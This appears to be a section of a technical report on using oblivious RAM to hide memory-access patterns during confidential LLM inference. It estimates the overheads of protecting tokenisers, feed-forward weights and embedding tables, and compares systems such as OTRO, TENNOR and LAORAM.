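A tree ORAM would cause a worse problem for a busy service. Every lookup moves blocks around the tree, so the program must finish one lookup before starting the next, even when they belong to different users. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the design that Hornetz and colleagues had tested, then ran it in a server that received 4,000-word prompts. The server never completed more than 0.9 requests per second, compared with 4.45 for an unprotected server.

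### How OTRO keeps rebuilds out of the way

Square-root ORAM would be fast enough without its rebuilds, so OTRO, the system by Lee and colleagues, does them while other work is going on. It can do this because the tokeniser's tables never change, which lets the program keep several copies, each in its own secret order, without passing updates between them.

One copy serves all lookups until its stash is full. The next copy then takes over, while background threads reshuffle the used one. The program switches after a fixed number of lookups, so the host learns nothing from the timing of the switch about which entries the program looked up.

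OTRO also uses a larger stash than usual, with room for 16,000 blocks for Llama 3.1 and 20,000 for Gemma. Llama 3.1's tables have about 408,000 entries, so a standard stash would be full after 639 lookups. Scanning the larger stash takes about 2 microseconds with vector instructions, roughly 20 times as long as scanning the standard one, but each copy lasts for about 1,000 tokens instead of 41.

Finding an entry must not leak information either, so OTRO calculates the address inside the processor's registers. A hash function gives the bucket number, and a secret permutation then gives the bucket's place in the current copy, so OTRO needs no position map. Each bucket holds 16 entries of 16 bytes. Vocabulary entries and merge rules share the same buckets, so the host cannot tell which kind the program looked up.

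A 100,000-word prompt would use up 111 copies of Llama's tables. To manage with fewer, OTRO splits the prompt into chunks of about 1,000 words. While the GPU processes one chunk, the CPU tokenises the next and rebuilds used copies. The number of copies rebuilt per second, $R$, then has to keep up with the GPU:

$$R \ge \frac{\tau P}{s}$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of lookups per token, $P$ the number of prompt tokens the GPU processes per second, and $s$ the number of lookups one copy can serve. For Llama-3.1-8B, the GPU uses up $15.5 \times 25{,}000 / 16{,}000 \approx 24$ copies per second, and the CPU can rebuild 28. Lee and colleagues found that 29 copies were enough.

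### OTRO's speed and its limits

Compared with an unprotected tokeniser, OTRO is slowest on short prompts. At 2,000 words, the time to first token was 1.8 to 2.1 times as long for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, because tokenising the first chunk doesn't overlap with any other work. The wait was still only about a quarter of a second. At 100,000 words, OTRO was 2.4% faster than the unprotected server for Llama and Qwen, and 4.1% faster for Gemma.

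The protected tokeniser was faster only because the unprotected server tokenised the whole prompt before the GPU started, although it could have worked in chunks too. Tokenisation takes about 4% of Llama's TTFT at this length, so chunking could have made the unprotected server up to 4% faster. OTRO's real overhead on very long prompts is therefore probably below 2% for Llama. Lee and colleagues also turned off a cache of earlier merges in every version they tested, because the cache leaks. An operator who now uses that cache would also lose its benefit.

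For Gemma-3-4B, OTRO could not hide the delay, and the TTFT stayed 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as on an unprotected server for prompts of more than 16,000 words. This small model processes prompts so fast that it uses up 48 copies per second, while the CPU can rebuild fewer than 14. A 100,000-word prompt needs about 115 copies. The server starts with 40, and rebuilding the other 75 takes about 5.5 seconds, longer than the 4.4 seconds an unprotected server needs for the whole prompt.

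At full speed, Gemma-3-12B uses 16.6 copies per second, also more than the CPU can rebuild. Lee and colleagues still count it among the models that meet the condition. It probably did well on long prompts because attention slows down as a prompt grows. At 100,000 words, its average speed implies that it uses only about 10 copies per second. A faster GPU could put larger models in the same position as Gemma-3-4B unless the CPU also improved.

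Under load, OTRO handled 4,000-word prompts at 4.40 requests per second, nearly matching the unprotected server's 4.45. But at that rate the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 17 seconds on either server, mostly in a queue. At a lighter load, with delays closer to what users would tolerate, the slowest 1% waited at least 2.3 seconds with OTRO and 1.8 seconds without it.

The copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 GB, depending on the model, and rebuilding needs extra temporary space. A tree ORAM with the same addressing method needs only 56 to 112 MB. OTRO also needs many processor threads for rebuilding. The guest in the test had 64 virtual processors, and a smaller machine might not keep up.

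Turning the answer's tokens back into text is much easier to protect. The model produces a token every few tens of milliseconds, and each needs one lookup. OTRO uses Circuit ORAM for these lookups. The ORAM takes 50 to 68 MB, and using it changed the time between tokens by less than 1%.

### What the host can still learn about the prompt

OTRO hides which entries the tokeniser looks up, but the host can still see the prompt's length and count the lookups. To measure what this reveals, Lee and colleagues took 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They assumed that the attacker had the whole collection and had to work out which prompt the user had sent. Identifying one prompt among 20,000 takes 14.29 bits of information.

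| What the host observes | Bits learned | Prompts still possible, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Every address, with no protection | 14.29 | 1 |
| Length and exact number of lookups | 12.69 | 3 |
| Length and padded number of lookups | 8.76 | 46 |
| Length only | 8.75 | 47 |

The number of lookups is about 3.2 times the number of bytes in the prompt, with small deviations that depend on the wording. To hide these deviations, OTRO adds dummy lookups until the total reaches a multiple of 1,600. This padding takes up to 91.5 milliseconds, though part of that time can overlap with the GPU's work. A 20-word question needs only about 350 real lookups, so most of its lookups would be dummies.

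The remaining 8.75 bits come from the length. For prompts of more than 500 bytes, the length alone left only about two candidates, because the host had a list of the 20,000 prompts and few of them have exactly the same length. A host without such a list would learn only how long the text was. An operator can also hide the length by padding prompts to a few fixed sizes, which adds computation.

A potentially more serious leak comes from the merging itself, which OTRO does not make oblivious. The tokeniser keeps the pieces of each word in a small buffer, and accesses to this buffer can reveal at most the word's length and the number of tokens in it. Lee and colleagues argue that the host already knows this from the length of the prompt. But individual word lengths reveal far more about a sentence than its total length does. The host would see only which 64-byte cache lines the program accessed,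 so it might learn only approximate word lengths. Lee and colleagues leave an oblivious version of this step to future work.

### Oblivious RAM for the weights

Jo and colleagues say ORAM is more principled than shuffling the weights but has higher overhead, which they do not measure. Counting how much data each method moves gives a rough estimate.

Take a down projection with 16,384 neurons, as in OPT-6.7b, and store each neuron's column as one block in Path ORAM. A tree with one leaf per neuron has 15 levels. With four blocks per bucket, the program reads 60 blocks to fetch one neuron and writes 60 back, a total of 120 transfers. If it needs a fraction $p$ of the $N$ neurons, the data it moves, relative to simply reading every column once, is

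$$\frac{120\,pN}{N} = 120\,p$$

ORAM therefore moves less data than dense reading only if fewer than 1 in 120 neurons (about 0.83%) are active. In this layer, that is 136 neurons.

None of the ReLU models that Jo and colleagues profiled is that sparse on average. OPT-6.7b activates an average of 1.48% of its neurons, so the program needs about 242 neurons and makes 29,000 transfers, 1.8 times as many as for dense reading. The least sparse model activates an average of 25.65%, which raises the ratio to 31. That model is probably ReluLLaMA-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, but the smaller tree would reduce the ratio only to about 29. For Llama-2-7b with half its activations dropped, the ratio would be at least 56.

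For OPT-6.7b, a server that can move 100 GB per second would take about 43 milliseconds per token to read the down projections of all 32 layers densely, and 76 milliseconds to fetch only the active neurons through Path ORAM. Path ORAM would also increase the memory needed for the down projections from 4 GiB to 32 GiB, because its tree has 32,767 buckets of four slots each, or about eight slots per neuron. The whole CVM in the experiments by Jo and colleagues had about 32 GiB.

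### Changing the assumptions

The estimate depends on the ORAM's settings, but no realistic setting changes the result for the less sparse models. The table varies the tree height and bucket size, and one row adds the stash scan that a CVM requires. The last row leaves out writes, which a real Path ORAM cannot do.

| Setting | Transfers per neuron | Break-even point | Compared with dense reading, 1.48% active | Compared with dense reading, 25.65% active |
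|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels, 4 blocks per bucket | 120 | 0.83% | 1.8 times | 31 times |
| 14 levels, 4 blocks per bucket | 112 | 0.89% | 1.7 times | 29 times |
| 15 levels, 5 blocks per bucket | 150 | 0.67% | 2.2 times | 38 times |
| 15 levels, 5 blocks per bucket, and a scan of a 114-block stash | 264 | 0.38% | 3.9 times | 68 times |
| 15 levels, 4 blocks per bucket, writes ignored | 60 | 1.67% | 0.9 times | 15 times |

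The processor's cache could change the result for OPT-6.7b. All paths share the buckets near the root, so fetching 242 neurons in a row uses many buckets repeatedly. The 242 paths contain 3,630 buckets in total, but on average only about 1,740 different ones. If the cache could hold every bucket until the program had finished with the layer, ORAM would move about 0.85 times as much data to and from memory as dense reading. With 25.65% of neurons active, it would still move 6.6 times as much, and the cache would have to hold about 420 MiB.

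This small advantage for the sparsest model would probably disappear in practice. The estimate leaves out the position map, the work of choosing where each block goes without revealing it, any encryption by the program itself, and the dummy requests that hide the number of active neurons. Adding dummy requests to bring the total from 242 to 300 raises the original ratio from 1.8 to 2.2. Dense reading is also simpler for the processor because the columns come one after another, and several threads can share the work. A tree ORAM has to fetch neurons one at a time, as the server test with the tokeniser showed.

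ORAM compares less well with dense reading when a server processes several tokens together, because dense reading can use each column for all the tokens while the column is in the cache. If OPT-6.7b processes eight tokens together and neurons fire independently, about 11% of the neurons fire for at least one of the tokens. ORAM would then move 13 times as much data as dense reading. This affects even a server with a single user, because it can process all the tokens of a prompt together.

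### Why OTRO's methods do not carry over

A square-root ORAM for the same layer would have a stash of 128 columns. An average token of OPT-6.7b needs about 242 neurons, so the stash would fill about twice per token, and the program would have to rebuild the layer each time. With 25.65% of neurons active, the stash would fill 33 times per token.

Background rebuilding, which works well for the tokeniser, would need far more memory traffic than a server can provide. At ten tokens per second, the 32 layers would use up about 600 shuffled copies per second. Even with a cache-efficient oblivious sort, each rebuild moves about 2.5 GiB. That comes to 1.6 TB per second, or 16 times the bandwidth of a server that can move 100 GB per second.

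A larger stash would not help either. OTRO can scan 16,000 blocks for every lookup because its blocks are tiny. A stash of 16,000 columns would hold almost all of the layer's 16,384 columns, and scanning it once would supply every neuron the program needed. Even the 128-column stash requires about 31,000 column reads per token, nearly twice the number of columns in the layer, although most of those reads would come from the cache.

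ORAM is also poorly suited to mixture-of-experts layers. If a layer uses eight of its 128 experts (6.25%) for each token and each expert is one block, the tree has eight levels and fetching an expert takes 64 transfers. Fetching eight experts takes 512 transfers, four times as many as reading all 128. Dividing the experts into smaller blocks would make the tree deeper and increase this ratio.

By the same arithmetic, ORAM is the better choice for the embedding table. The program needs one of the 32,000 rows in Llama-2-7b's table, and a tree with 16 levels supplies it in 128 transfers. Umar and colleagues likewise found in their measurements that Circuit ORAM was faster than scanning the table.

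### An oblivious sparse network in practice

The closest existing system to oblivious sparse inference is TENNOR, which Qu and colleagues designed to train classifiers with very wide output layers. These layers have one neuron per label, and the test networks had between about 31,000 and 325,000 labels.

TENNOR sorts the output neurons into buckets with a type of hash function that tends to group similar items. For each training example, the program selects the buckets most likely to hold the neurons relevant to it. Fetching each bucket through ORAM would be slow, so the program collects the requests for a whole batch in an oblivious hash table. It then goes through every bucket in a fixed order and copies the contents to the examples that need them. It writes the updated neurons back in the same way. The host sees a full pass over the layer whatever the examples contain.

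Qu and colleagues compared TENNOR with a version of the same training method that fetched everything through Path ORAM. The table gives the time for one batch of 32 examples:

| Number of labels | Path ORAM, one thread | TENNOR, 8 threads | TENNOR, 44 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 681 seconds | 248 seconds |
| 92,814 | 16 hours | 2,086 seconds | 696 seconds |
| 325,056 | 208 hours | 4,718 seconds | 1,578 seconds |

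TENNOR was 13 to 470 times faster than the Path ORAM version, but not all of the speedup comes from replacing ORAM with a scan. The Path ORAM version could use only one thread, and it needed 50 hash tables, while TENNOR's new hashing method needs only one. However, the Path ORAM version also gave weaker protection, since some of its accesses still depended on the data.

Even the faster system takes 26 minutes to process 32 examples with 325,056 labels on 44 threads, and one pass over the training data would take about 2.8 years. Nearly all the time is spent fetching neurons. Most of that goes to oblivious sorting, which matches requests to buckets, and only a small part to the scan.

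Dense computation would probably be much faster for these networks, and it is oblivious without any sorting. TENNOR normally reveals which input features of an example are nonzero. Qu and colleagues found that computing the first layer for every possible feature would hide this and add at most 0.07% to the time per batch. For the largest dataset, that means about 6.6 billion multiplications in roughly one second. Computing the full output layer for 32 examples, including the backward pass for training, takes about 4 billion multiplications. At a similar speed, a batch would take seconds instead of 26 minutes.

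Inference is simpler than training because the program only reads the weights and never has to combine updates to them. But as in training, once a program reads a whole layer to hide which neurons it needs, multiplying by all the layer's weights is usually easier than picking out the active neurons in secret.

### Knowing requests in advance, and special hardware

Earlier work on embedding tables reduced ORAM's overhead by fetching several entries at once. *LAORAM* (Rajat, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) does this during training, when the upcoming examples are known in advance. If entries 1 and 5 will be needed together, LAORAM assigns both to the same leaf, so reading one path retrieves both. Grouping entries this way can crowd a path, so LAORAM also uses larger buckets near the root. In the paper's tests, it was 5 times faster than Path ORAM on a recommendation dataset and 5.4 times faster on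 a language dataset.

An LLM cannot look ahead in this way because each token it generates depends on the previous ones. The program could still assign the same leaf to neurons that often fire together. If neurons came in groups of four that always fired together, ORAM would need a quarter as many path reads, and the break-even point would rise from 0.83% to 3.3%. That would be enough for OPT-6.7b but not for the less sparse models. Real groups would fire together less consistently, so the number of path reads would depend on the text unless the program padded it. Rajat and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot observe the stash, which is not true of a program running inside a CVM.

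Ye and colleagues proposed Palermo, a hardware memory controller that runs the ORAM itself and works on parts of several requests at once. A controller inside the processor could also keep the stash out of the host's view, but the cloud machines that operators rent today have no such controller. Overlapping requests mainly reduces the time spent waiting for memory, and every block on each path still has to be moved. Palermo would therefore suit small, frequent lookups better than a feed-forward layer, where memory bandwidth is already the main limit.
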